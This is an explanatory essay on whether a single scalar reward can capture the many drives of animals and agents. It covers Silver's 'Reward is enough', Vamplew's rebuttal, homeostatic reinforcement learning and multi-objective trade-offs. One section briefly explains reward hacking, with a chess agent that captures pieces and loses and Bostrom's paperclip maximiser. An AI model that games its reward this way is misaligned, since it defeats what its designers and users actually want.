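# Whether a single scalar reward can capture the many drives of evolved agents

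## What are scalar reward and the "reward is enough" hypothesis?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. The reward is usually a scalar, meaning that the system receives a single number at each step, however many things it has to attend to. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximizing such a reward could account for intelligence in both animals and machines. Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals and people act on many drives (internal motives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain) and that reward should be a vector, a list with one number for each objective. The disagreement matters for how engineers should build agents and for whether intelligence should be defined in terms of reward.

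### Agents, states and rewards

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, sets out the usual model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for every state.

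In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state and action. Most of the literature assumes one, though it can be hard to provide in practice. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft whose task is to shear a sheep for its wool. A single moment of the game may not show whether the agent has succeeded.

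The textbook's example is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. A robot that never stops working could pile up an infinite sum, so researchers usually discount: they multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The return from time *t* is then

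Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a can on the next step counts as 1, a can one step later as 0.9 and the one after that as 0.81. A robot that waits forever and receives one can per step has a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. When outcomes are random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

In an example with invented numbers, waiting brings the robot one can per step and a completed search brings two. A search has an even chance of taking a high battery down to low, and an even chance of running a low battery flat, after which the robot must be rescued. Starting on a high charge, searching when the charge is high and recharging when it is low has an expected return of about 13.8, while always searching has an expected return of 8.75. If the penalty for a rescue falls from 3 to 0.5, the return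 from always searching rises to about 14.4, making it the better policy, because a rescue also refills the battery and the penalty is now small. The robot and the office are unchanged, so the designer's choice of penalty determines which policy is better. Setting the reward for a rescue at −3 means deciding that one rescue weighs as much as three cans.

States and actions in this framework can be long lists of values. An agent controlling a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that makes a useful chemical, might read many sensors and set both a temperature and a stirring rate. "Rewards, on the other hand, are always single numbers," Sutton and Barto write. For a robot arm that should move objects quickly and smoothly, they suggest a reward of +1 for each object it puts in place and a small deduction for jerky motion, which combines speed and smoothness into one number.

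Sutton and Barto treat an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of the environment, not the agent. They put the reward in the environment too, even though a body presumably computes its own rewards. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will lies outside it. The agent in a squirrel is therefore something like the part of the brain that makes decisions, and hunger comes from outside it.

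### From McCarthy's goals to a reward

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". But in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) answered "Not yet" to the question of whether a solid definition existed that didn't refer to human intelligence, because nobody could characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He also rejected the idea that a machine either is or is not intelligent, because intelligence involves many mechanisms and computers had only some of them. His definition refers to goals in the plural but doesn't explain how to specify one or what an agent should do when two of them conflict.

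Silver and colleagues quote McCarthy and fill that gap with reinforcement learning. They represent a goal as a cumulative reward, and different goals in different worlds as different reward signals in different environments. They define reward as "a special scalar observation" that arrives at every time step and measures progress towards the goal at that instant. They therefore assume a single number from the start and do not derive it from anything about intelligence.

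"Reward is enough" does give a reason to think that little is lost by using a single scalar reward. It says that such a reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and attitudes that favour or avoid risk. The paper later lists multi-objective learning, in which an agent balances several objectives, among the variants that researchers formulate separately instead of working on the general problem of maximising reward. It argues that a solution to a specialised problem does not usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem will also solve the special cases. This makes having several objectives a special case of maximising one reward, though the paper states this in passing and offers no proof.

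### One reward, many abilities

In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues argue mainly against giving each ability its own objective. Researchers have framed perception as recognizing objects, language as parsing or sentiment analysis, and social intelligence as finding an equilibrium in a game. Each of these approaches has made progress, but researchers still have to combine the resulting abilities, and none of the approaches explains why an animal would want the ability. On Silver and colleagues' account, an animal can tell crocodiles from logs because doing so helps it avoid being eaten.

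"Reward is enough" uses as its leading example a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To keep hunger down, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, understand how nuts behave, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels about where the store is. Maximising this one reward therefore requires perception, knowledge, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need a similar range of abilities, including language to predict the next mess from what people say and social skill to encourage small children to make less mess.

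*Reward is Enough* argues that almost any reward could produce intelligence, because intelligence comes from the difficulty of the world. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or reproductive success, or minimised pain, would still have to see, move and manipulate things. In a more extreme example, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery and eventually build a corporation. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) restates the idea as the claim that simple reward functions can suffice if the environment is complex enough.

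However, the squirrel example doesn't explain how an animal weighs one drive against another. The paper presents survival, pain and reproduction as alternatives to hunger, one reward at a time, but a real squirrel can be hungry and wary of hawks at the same moment.

"Reward is enough" cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as evidence from a working system. In 2007 McCarthy had called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He suspected that a player has to divide the board into parts, analyse each part and then work out how they interact. Earlier research on Go had used separate methods for openings, shape, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues report that it used that signal to find new opening sequences, learn how local battles affect one another and balance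 territory against influence, with no separate step to join these skills. The same method learned quite different skills in chess and in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

This is good evidence that one reward can produce many abilities, but it is no evidence about conflicting goals, because Go has a single, undisputed goal. *Reward is Enough* itself calls its examples far narrower than anything an animal faces. McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, describe most environments in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". The paper therefore presents its further claim, that powerful learning agents in rich environments will in practice become generally intelligent, only as a conjecture, with no guarantee of how much experience they would need.

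### Two hypotheses with similar names

The reward hypothesis is older than the 2021 paper. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, credits it to Sutton and dates it to 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be modeled well as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal. The hypothesis concerns what rewards can express. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas that have shaped their field. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify exactly what conditions goals must meet for it to hold.

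The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that rewards can represent all goals. Their own hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal.

The reward hypothesis and the "reward is enough" hypothesis could each be true without the other. If someone found a goal that no scalar reward can capture, the reward hypothesis would be false, but an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles might still become as intelligent as "Reward Is Enough" suggests. Even if a scalar reward can capture every goal, agents that maximize a single reward might never learn to talk in any environment we can build.

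"Reward is Enough" argues that an agent pursuing some other goal would learn language because it helps with that goal, without being rewarded for language itself. The paper distinguishes this from the much weaker claim that an agent can be taught almost any behaviour by rewarding that behaviour directly, for instance with a reward for each grammatical sentence. Reward would then be "enough" for language only in a trivial sense.

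### Fitness, an animal's reward and a designer's reward

The word "reward" covers several things in this debate, and some of the arguments depend on sliding from one to another.

Fitness is reproductive success, the quantity on which natural selection acts over generations of a population. A squirrel has signals such as hunger, pain and warmth, but none that reports at each moment how many descendants it will leave. If its brain learns from a reward, the reward must come from signals like these. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, connect reward to fitness by asking which reward functions lead to evolutionary success across a range of environments. A reward can do well on that test without resembling fitness. For example, a liking for sweet food does not measure offspring, but in many environments an animal that has it will eat better and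 leave more of them.

Silver and colleagues distinguish fitness from an animal's own reward. They suggest that the maximisation of fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an intrinsic reward, in the service of fitness, may explain how it becomes an adult's. Elsewhere they apply the distinction less strictly. They call reproductive success one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence, and they list hunger and reproduction together as examples of an animal's overall reward. This matters because they describe fitness as a single quantity, so anyone who substitutes it for the animal's own reward assumes, without evidence from animals, that this reward is a scalar.

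A designer's reward is different again, because it is a number that an engineer writes down to get something done. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. If it also earns reward for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward without doing what its designer wanted. Murphy illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an agent that is rewarded for the number of paper clips it makes and turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. Its user cared about many other things, as people do, but forgot to include them in the reward. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the fault lies in using a single number or only in using the wrong one.

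### Four questions to keep apart

Someone who says that scalar reward is, or is not, enough may be answering any of these:

- Can one scalar reward express every goal, or every pattern of preference, that an agent might have? Mathematics can decide this, by a proof or a counterexample, and no observation of squirrels will help.
- Does one scalar reward describe what animals and people in fact pursue? This calls for experiments on how they choose between unlike things, such as food and safety, and for recordings from their brains. A reward that reproduces an animal's choices from the outside need not exist anywhere inside it.
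- Is the pursuit of one scalar reward enough for intelligence to arise? The answer turns on environments and on learning. An agent with a very dull goal might do, if the world is demanding enough.
- Should the designers of artificial agents use one? An engineer could grant that a suitable number exists for every purpose and still prefer to keep several, because nobody knows how to find the right number in advance.

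## Do many drives need many rewards, or can one number weigh them all?

The squirrel in "Reward is enough" pursues one reward at a time. "Scalar reward is not enough" argues that an agent with a scalar reward must pursue either one drive alone or some combination of drives in a single number, and that neither describes a real animal. Defenders of scalar reward think one number can adequately represent every drive, provided that the agent's state includes the condition of its body.

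### The case for many rewards

The critics accept that evolution works on a single quantity, fitness, but they distinguish fitness from what animals pursue. Animals pursue primary reinforcers, outcomes they find rewarding without having to learn to, such as food, water, sexual contact and the company of their own kind. An animal that pursues these things tends to leave offspring, whether or not its brain represents reproduction as a goal.

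Evolved agents have many reinforcers. Hunger alone involves several, because a body needs many nutrients and an animal may seek a particular one. Salt activates taste receptors, internal signals linked to eating, and detectors that track the concentration of the blood, all of which affect how much an animal values salt at a given moment. For humans, the critics add moral concerns, such as equality and group loyalty, and the ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and colleagues identified across cultures, including security, hedonism and autonomy.

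An agent can have many reinforcers and still have only one reward. The can-collecting robot gains reward when it collects a can and loses reward when it has to be rescued, and a single number covers both. The critics therefore need to show that an animal's drives can't be combined in this way. They base their case on timescales, exchange rates and generality.

Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or even days. The critics conclude that one signal could not combine the two. They think it is practically impossible to make a meaningful trade-off between objectives that work on very different timescales within a single step of learning.

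The critics accept that the brain may have something like a common currency, a single internal scale on which it compares unlike options. But the exchange rate between food or water and that currency depends on the state of the body. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, and water to a thirsty one. The critics think this limits any account that gives the animal a single objective.

Silver and colleagues had treated learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising one reward. The critics argue that the single reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry, and a method that handles any number of entries also handles one. A method built for scalars can't handle vectors in the same way, because turning a vector into a number loses information. For example, a total of 7 could be 5 for food and 2 for water, or 2 for food and 5 for water. They add that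 maximising a weighted sum cannot produce some good compromises, and that no scalar can represent a strict ranking of objectives.

### What the critics concede

The critics agree that a scalar reward is enough for some of the abilities that Silver and colleagues hoped to explain, including knowledge, learning and imitation, though a vector might make these more efficient. They also agree that agents maximising a scalar reward can learn to communicate, and can even develop languages with a structure of their own. But they doubt that such a reward accounts for human conversation, in which a speaker may want to persuade somebody without losing that person's trust. On generalisation, they accept that a scalar agent may handle unfamiliar situations, but argue that it has no basis for handling a new task or a change in what its users want.

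The critics still disagree about perception. An animal that stops to identify a distant shape gains accuracy but loses time, and the best balance between the two changes as its eyesight fails. A young animal might do well to look carefully before deciding whether to run, while an old one with poor eyesight might do better to run at once. The critics think a vector with separate entries for time and accuracy would adapt to this change more readily than a scalar with a fixed trade-off.

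This is a weak example, because the right behaviour can change while the reward stays the same. Suppose a squirrel loses a meal worth 1 if it runs away, and loses 100 if a hawk catches it. If a young squirrel faces a 0.5% risk of capture while it waits to identify the shape, it loses 0.5 on average by waiting, plus a little for the times when it has to run after all. If an old squirrel needs longer and faces a 3% risk, it loses 3 on average by waiting. Under the same scalar reward, the young squirrel should therefore look and the old one should flee. Time and accuracy matter here only because they affect whether the squirrel eats or is caught, so they need no rewards of their own. A similar reply applies to the persuasion example, at least where trust matters because it leads to rewards in later conversations, which the return already counts.

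The critics also allow that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution gave animals a sense of taste that rewards them long before food benefits them. They object that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that designing agents with several objectives from the start is more practical. But they grant that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is theoretical, and that such practical considerations "do not constitute an argument against the hypothesis".

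This concession covers several practical problems. The right number may be hard to find, slow to learn from, risky to rely on and awkward to change later. These problems matter to an engineer, but they don't show that an animal's drives cannot fit into one number. The argument for that claim has to rest on timescales, exchange rates and generality.

### Putting the body into the state

In their online forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton took the opposing view after their 2015 talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning, stating that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

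In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) interpret the reward hypothesis as the claim that problems with several objectives can always be converted into problems with one. This is more charitable than the literal reading, that such problems don't exist, which is hard to believe because people can be hungry and tired at the same time. The conversion has two steps. The first is to choose a scalarisation function, which turns the vector of values into one number. The second is to find an ordinary decision problem, with a single reward that adds up over time, in which every policy's expected return equals the number the function gives it. If the function is a weighted sum, the second step is automatic, because weighting the rewards before adding them up gives the same result as weighting them afterwards. Other functions make the second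 step harder.

The weights of hunger and thirst keep changing, which seems to rule out a weighted sum. Defenders of a single reward respond by including the animal's energy and water levels in the state. One fixed function can then give food a high reward when the animal is hungry and a low one when it is sated, just as a single taxi tariff can charge more at night. Researchers call this state augmentation. They add information to the state until a reward that depends only on the present state and action is sufficient.

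Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had worked out such a function years before the dispute. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. Their theory describes the body by a list of these variables, H = (h₁, h₂, …), and gives each an ideal value or set point, written h*. It then measures how far the body is from its ideal condition:

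D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive. Since hunger and thirst are drives too, "total drive" is a clearer name for it. The exponents n and m are free parameters that control how steeply the total rises and how the needs affect one another. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line or Euclidean distance. (The 2014 paper gives this case as n = m = 1, a slip that Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, correct.)

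Eating or drinking changes the body by some amount K, and the reward is the resulting fall in total drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The reward r is a single number, however many variables the body has. The theory revives an idea from Clark Hull, whose account of motivation as drive reduction dominated psychology in the 1940s and 1950s, and combines it with modern learning algorithms.

### Food and water in one number

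A hypothetical squirrel has two needs, energy and water, each with a set point of 10, and its total drive is the Euclidean distance from (10, 10). At energy 4 and water 9, it is 6 units short of energy and 1 short of water, so its total drive is √(36 + 1) ≈ 6.08. One unit of food would raise its energy to 5 and reduce its total drive to √(25 + 1) ≈ 5.10, for a reward of about 0.98. One unit of water would reduce its total drive to 6, for a reward of about 0.08. The table repeats the calculation for other bodily states.

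| Energy | Water | Total drive | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 6.08 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 4 | 6.08 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.00 | 1.00 | −0.08 |

At energy 4 and water 9, a unit of food is worth about twelve times as much as a unit of water, and at energy 9 and water 4 the ratio is reversed. The exchange rate changes by a factor of more than a hundred while the formula stays the same. This answers the argument from exchange rates as the critics state it, because we would expect the rate to change under a fixed scalar function whose inputs include hunger and thirst.

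The same function has other consequences that experiments on animals can test. Thirst lowers the value of food. With energy at 4, a unit of food gives a reward of 1.00 when water is at its set point and 0.68 when water is at 4. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another. For instance, calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Drinking past the set point gives a negative reward, so they predict that the value of a portion rises with its size and then falls. Some earlier models, in which reward is the size of the portion multiplied by the level of deprivation, predict a steady rise.

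So the theory can be wrong. This matters because a defender who can put anything into the state, and choose any function of it, risks having a theory that fits every possible choice and predicts nothing. Even if the theory succeeds, that would not show that an animal computes r internally. An animal that kept hunger and thirst separate until it had to choose, and only then compared them by the same formula, would behave the same way.

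### Pain now and hunger later

The argument from timescales assumes that the trade-off has to be settled within a single step. An agent in reinforcement learning maximises its return, however, and the return covers the whole future. Keramati and Gutkin prove a result that shows what this means for bodily needs. Write D₀ for the total drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for its later values. The discounted sum of rewards works out as

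D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The squirrel cannot change D₀, so maximising its return is the same as minimising the discounted sum of its future deviations from the set point. An agent that seeks this reward therefore also looks after its body.

The result requires a discount factor γ below 1. Suppose the squirrel, at energy 4 and water 9, can have one unit of food and one of water, in either order. Without discounting, both orders earn 1.08, because the sum depends only on where the squirrel starts and ends. With γ = 0.9, eating first earns 1.07 and drinking first earns 0.98, so the squirrel meets its larger need first. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount future rewards to stay healthy. Without discounting, a dangerous detour would not lower the animal's total reward, provided the animal made up for it in the end.

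The drive function can represent differences in urgency. For simplicity, let total drive be the sum of the squared deviations (n = 2 and m = 1). A squirrel with a thorn in its foot has a pain level of 5, which contributes 25 to its total drive at every step until the thorn comes out. If its energy is 1 unit short, an hour's delay in eating raises the shortfall to 2 and adds only 3 to total drive. If its energy is already 8 units short, the same delay adds 17. The same function therefore makes eating less urgent in the morning, when the shortfall is small, than at night, when it is large. The critics' example shows that needs grow at different speeds, which a function of the body's condition can express.

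The critics would have a stronger case if an animal discounted future pain and future food at different rates. Two returns with different discount factors do not add up to a return with a single factor, unless the state includes a clock that lets the weight on each drive shrink at its own rate. But the critics do not claim that animals discount this way, and their contrast between pain and hunger is not evidence for it.

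Digestion raises a different problem, because food and water restore the body some time after the animal swallows them, while learning works best when the reward comes at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a mouthful will do for the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate. As evidence, they cite a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist David McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking once it had drunk enough. The second group never switched, although the water would have relieved its thirst just as well. When McFarland varied the share of water that arrived by each route, only the total amount determined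 when the animals stopped.

Reinforcement and satiation thus depend on different signals, but the model combines them in a single reward. Signals from the mouth provide an estimate of how food will change the body's internal state, and the gut then changes that state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt appetite, which likewise combines signals from the tongue and the blood. On this account, saccharin attracts animals because its taste leads them to expect energy that it does not contain.

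An agent that maximises a return will also act before a need arises. In a 1980 experiment, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and always gave a distinctive cue first. The rats' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept the sum of later deviations small. Yoshida and colleagues add the case of fever, in which the body temporarily moves its temperature away from the set point, which helps bring the immune system back to normal. One scalar reward can therefore readily handle a conflict between two needs over different periods.

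### A drive that is about somebody else

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that the body has a system to regulate. They leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty as a challenge for future work. The theory therefore leaves out almost all of the human values on the critics' list.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) extended the method to one social motive. It drew on experiments in which a capuchin monkey with food shares it through a mesh with a monkey that has none. In the simplest simulation, two agents each have high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at every step. Only one agent, the possessor, can reach food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends early if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

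A possessor that responded only to its own energy rarely shared, and the runs stayed short. Letting it see its partner's energy made little difference. Sharing appeared when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's drive, so that the partner's hunger reduced the possessor's reward. Runs then became long, and a possessor that could also see its partner's energy learned to pass food when the partner needed it.

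The experiment shows that concern for another can be counted in the same total as hunger. The researchers chose the weight of one half themselves, so the experiment gives no evidence about how monkeys weigh a companion's needs against their own. It also gives little evidence about values such as fairness or autonomy, for which nobody has proposed a set point.

### When the reward depends on the past

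The energy in a squirrel's body is a running total of what it has eaten, less what it has used. Many other goals also depend on totals, and for these the folding reply needs the agent to keep track of what it has received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has two objectives and is scored on the smaller of its two totals. Its first step brings it (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and always leads to the same place. It can then choose between another (4, 0) and (0, 4). If it remembers what it received, it picks the other one, finishes on (4, 4) and scores 4 every time. If it knows only where it is, it guesses wrong half the time and scores 2 on average.

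Adding the running totals to the state solves this problem. In the example, a single reward can then equal the change in the agent's score at each step. The first reward is 0, because the smaller total is still 0, and the second is 4 if the agent chooses well and 0 otherwise. These rewards always add up to the final score. Keramati and Gutkin's reward works the same way, but it measures the fall in total drive instead of the rise in score.

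Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in general form in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They add to the state a quantity called stock, which tracks the rewards received so far, adjusted for discounting. An agent that knows its stock no longer needs to remember its whole history to solve several problems, including homeostatic regulation, in which it tries to keep several totals near a target. They also show how to design rewards that turn such problems into ordinary reinforcement learning, though standard methods do not work for all the objectives they study.

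In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues raise several objections to combining rewards in this way. One concerns an agent that should maximise one total while keeping another above a threshold. They argue that the agent can receive its reward only at the end of the task, because the second total may pass the threshold and then fall below it again, and that such rare rewards make learning slow. In a task without discounting, the agent can instead receive each change in its score as a reward when it happens, with a deduction whenever the second total falls back below the threshold. In any case, they accept that slow learning does not contradict the hypothesis.

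They also ask why anyone who has put the separate totals into the state would then make the agent learn from one number. This is reasonable advice to a designer, but it has less force against the hypothesis, which requires the reward to be a scalar and places no such limit on the state. The folding reply moves all the information about the separate drives from the reward into the state. This also weakens the argument from generality, because adding food and water together loses information if the agent receives only the sum, but not if it can also feel both hunger and thirst, as a squirrel can.

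State augmentation has drawbacks. Roijers and colleagues warn that adding history can enlarge the state space until the problem is intractable. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent still needs its reward signals after it has stopped learning, because it uses them to keep its totals up to date. For example, engineers who train a robot to fold clothes may fit the workshop with thermal cameras and motion sensors to measure its success. A robot that relies on running totals still needs that equipment after training, unlike an ordinary scalar agent.

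A learned model of the rewards is only a partial substitute. In the small example, it would predict the average of the first step, (2, 2), and the agent would have to guess again. If there were also a safe route that always ended on (3, 3), an agent without real rewards should take it and settle for 3.

An animal already has the augmented state that a scalar reward would need, since it senses hunger and thirst throughout its life. Switching to a vector reward would not remove this requirement. Vamplew and Foale state that the need for an augmented state does not depend on the algorithm, so an agent that judges a reward vector by a nonlinear function also has to keep track of its reward totals.

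A more fundamental objection in the forum post concerns how an agent applies a utility function when outcomes are uncertain. The agent can score each possible outcome and then average the scores, or it can average the outcomes first and score the average. Suppose a policy ends on (4, 0) half the time and on (0, 4) the other half, and the score is again the smaller total. Both outcomes score 0, so the average score is 0, but the average outcome is (2, 2), which scores 2. An agent that receives its reward as a single number can pursue only the average score.

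For a delivery company that cares about its balance over thousands of trips, the score of the average may be the right measure, and folding the objectives into a single reward then fails. That measure is much less plausible for hunger and thirst. A squirrel with plenty of food and no water gains nothing from the fact that the same policy could have given it plenty of water and no food. Whether scoring comes before or after averaging also matters for a point about social intelligence in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Ordinary games always have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, while games with several objectives may have none. If each player scores every outcome before averaging, the game becomes an ordinary one and is again guaranteed to have an equilibrium.

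### One complicated objective

A commenter in an online discussion of multi-objective learning gave a short version of the argument for a single scalar reward. If an agent calculates a vector of values V and then combines them into one number with a scalarising function S, the commenter said, it is doing ordinary single-objective learning, with S(V) as its one complicated objective.

Vamplew and colleagues accept in their post that their own multi-objective agents also turn a vector of rewards into a single number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this happens outside the agent, which receives only the result. A multi-objective agent receives the vector and combines its entries when it has to choose, so it can learn about each objective separately and change the combination later. Someone can also look at the separate values to see why the agent acted as it did. These differences bear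 on how engineers should build an agent.

In an animal, it is harder to say whether drives are combined inside or outside the agent, because there is no natural boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto treat the body as part of the environment and place the calculation of reward there too. By that convention, a squirrel has a scalar reward if its brain merges hunger and thirst before any learning takes place, and a vector reward if the learning parts of its brain receive them separately. Its behaviour might be the same in both cases, so only a look inside the brain could tell them apart.

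Scalars are by definition a special case of vectors, as the critics point out, but this does not show that anything needs a reward with more than one number. Bowling and colleagues grant that vector rewards can express some preferences that scalar rewards cannot, and that these preferences violate at least one of the conditions they set for rational preference. The critics need to show that animals' drives involve such preferences, and neither the number of drives nor their shifting weights is enough to establish this.

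Hamidi and Deacon (2026) reach the same view in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, although they doubt that a scalar reward can capture the goals of living things. They write that "Multiplicity alone does not defeat the reward hypothesis", because a fixed function can merge the drives and the state can absorb weights that depend on context. They think the obstacle is the form that a drive takes.

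The squirrel's total drive, measured as its distance from the set point, is 10 when energy is at 10 and water is at 0, and 9.9 when both are at 3. By this formula the two conditions are almost equally bad, although a squirrel with no water is dead and one with both at 3 is only in poor shape. A steeper function would widen the gap, but the penalty for death would still be finite, so enough food could outweigh it. That may be correct, since animals do risk their lives for food. Hamidi and Deacon think instead that a drive with a lethal limit works as a condition the animal has to meet, and that no reward maximised on average can represent such a condition.

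## Which trade-offs does a weighted sum of rewards miss?

Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies in a footnote that some good compromises lie in concave regions of the set of best trade-offs, where the set's edge dents inward, and that no choice of weights favours them. This claim's truth depends on whether the agent may choose at random, but whether it counts against scalar reward depends on whether the agent should care about each outcome or the average outcome.

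### Comparing returns that are vectors

When an agent receives a vector reward, its return is also a vector, because each entry adds up separately. Unlike two unequal numbers, two vectors often can't be ranked. For example, a return of (3, 0) is better than (1, 1) on the first objective but worse on the second.

One vector return dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so (3, 1) dominates (1, 1). The Pareto front consists of the achievable returns that no other achievable return dominates. From a point on the front, an agent can gain on one objective only by losing on another.

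To choose between points on the front, the agent needs a utility function, which is a scalarisation function that expresses somebody's preferences. A linear utility function, or weighted sum, suits a mine that produces two minerals, because their market prices can serve as the weights. Roijers and colleagues also describe a mine owner with clients for both minerals, who might prefer a site with a little of each to two richer sites that each have only one. If the mixed site is poor enough, no prices would make it the most valuable of the three, so an owner who prefers it must have a nonlinear utility function. Roijers and colleagues require only that utility never falls when every objective stays the same or improves.

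### A taxi with three options

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. It starts in A and can make three moves before it has to recharge. A move is either a ride within the current neighbourhood, which earns one point for that neighbourhood, or an empty drive to the other one. The taxi can give three rides in A, for a return of (3, 0). It can give one ride in each, with a drive in between, for (1, 1). Or it can drive to B and give two rides there, for (0, 2). None of these returns dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

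Let a ride in A have weight w and a ride in B weight 1 − w. Then (3, 0) scores 3w, (1, 1) scores 1 and (0, 2) scores 2(1 − w). For (1, 1) to beat both of the others, w must be below 1/3 and also above 1/2, which is impossible.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score of (3, 0) | Score of (1, 1) | Score of (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

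On a graph with rides in A along one axis and rides in B along the other, (1, 1) lies below the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 2). Choosing weights is like fixing the angle of a ruler and sliding it away from the origin until it touches the last option. The ruler always ends at (3, 0), (0, 2) or both, so no choice of weights selects (1, 1).

If utility is the product of the two returns, the three options score 0, 1 and 0, so (1, 1) is best. Peng and colleagues use the square root of this product, known as Nash social welfare, which ranks the options the same way. The critics are right about a taxi that must pick one of these options outright.

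### Letting the taxi toss a coin

Suppose instead that the taxi tosses a fair coin at the start of its shift and serves only A on heads and only B on tails. Its average return is (1.5, 1), which dominates (1, 1), so (1, 1) is no longer on the Pareto front. If the taxi chooses A with 40% probability, its average return is (1.2, 1.2), which is better than (1, 1) on both objectives. By varying the probability, the taxi can reach any average return on the line between the extremes.

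The taxi doesn't have to remember the toss, because after the first move its location shows which neighbourhood it is serving. A stationary policy, which depends only on the present state, is therefore enough as long as the state includes the number of moves left.

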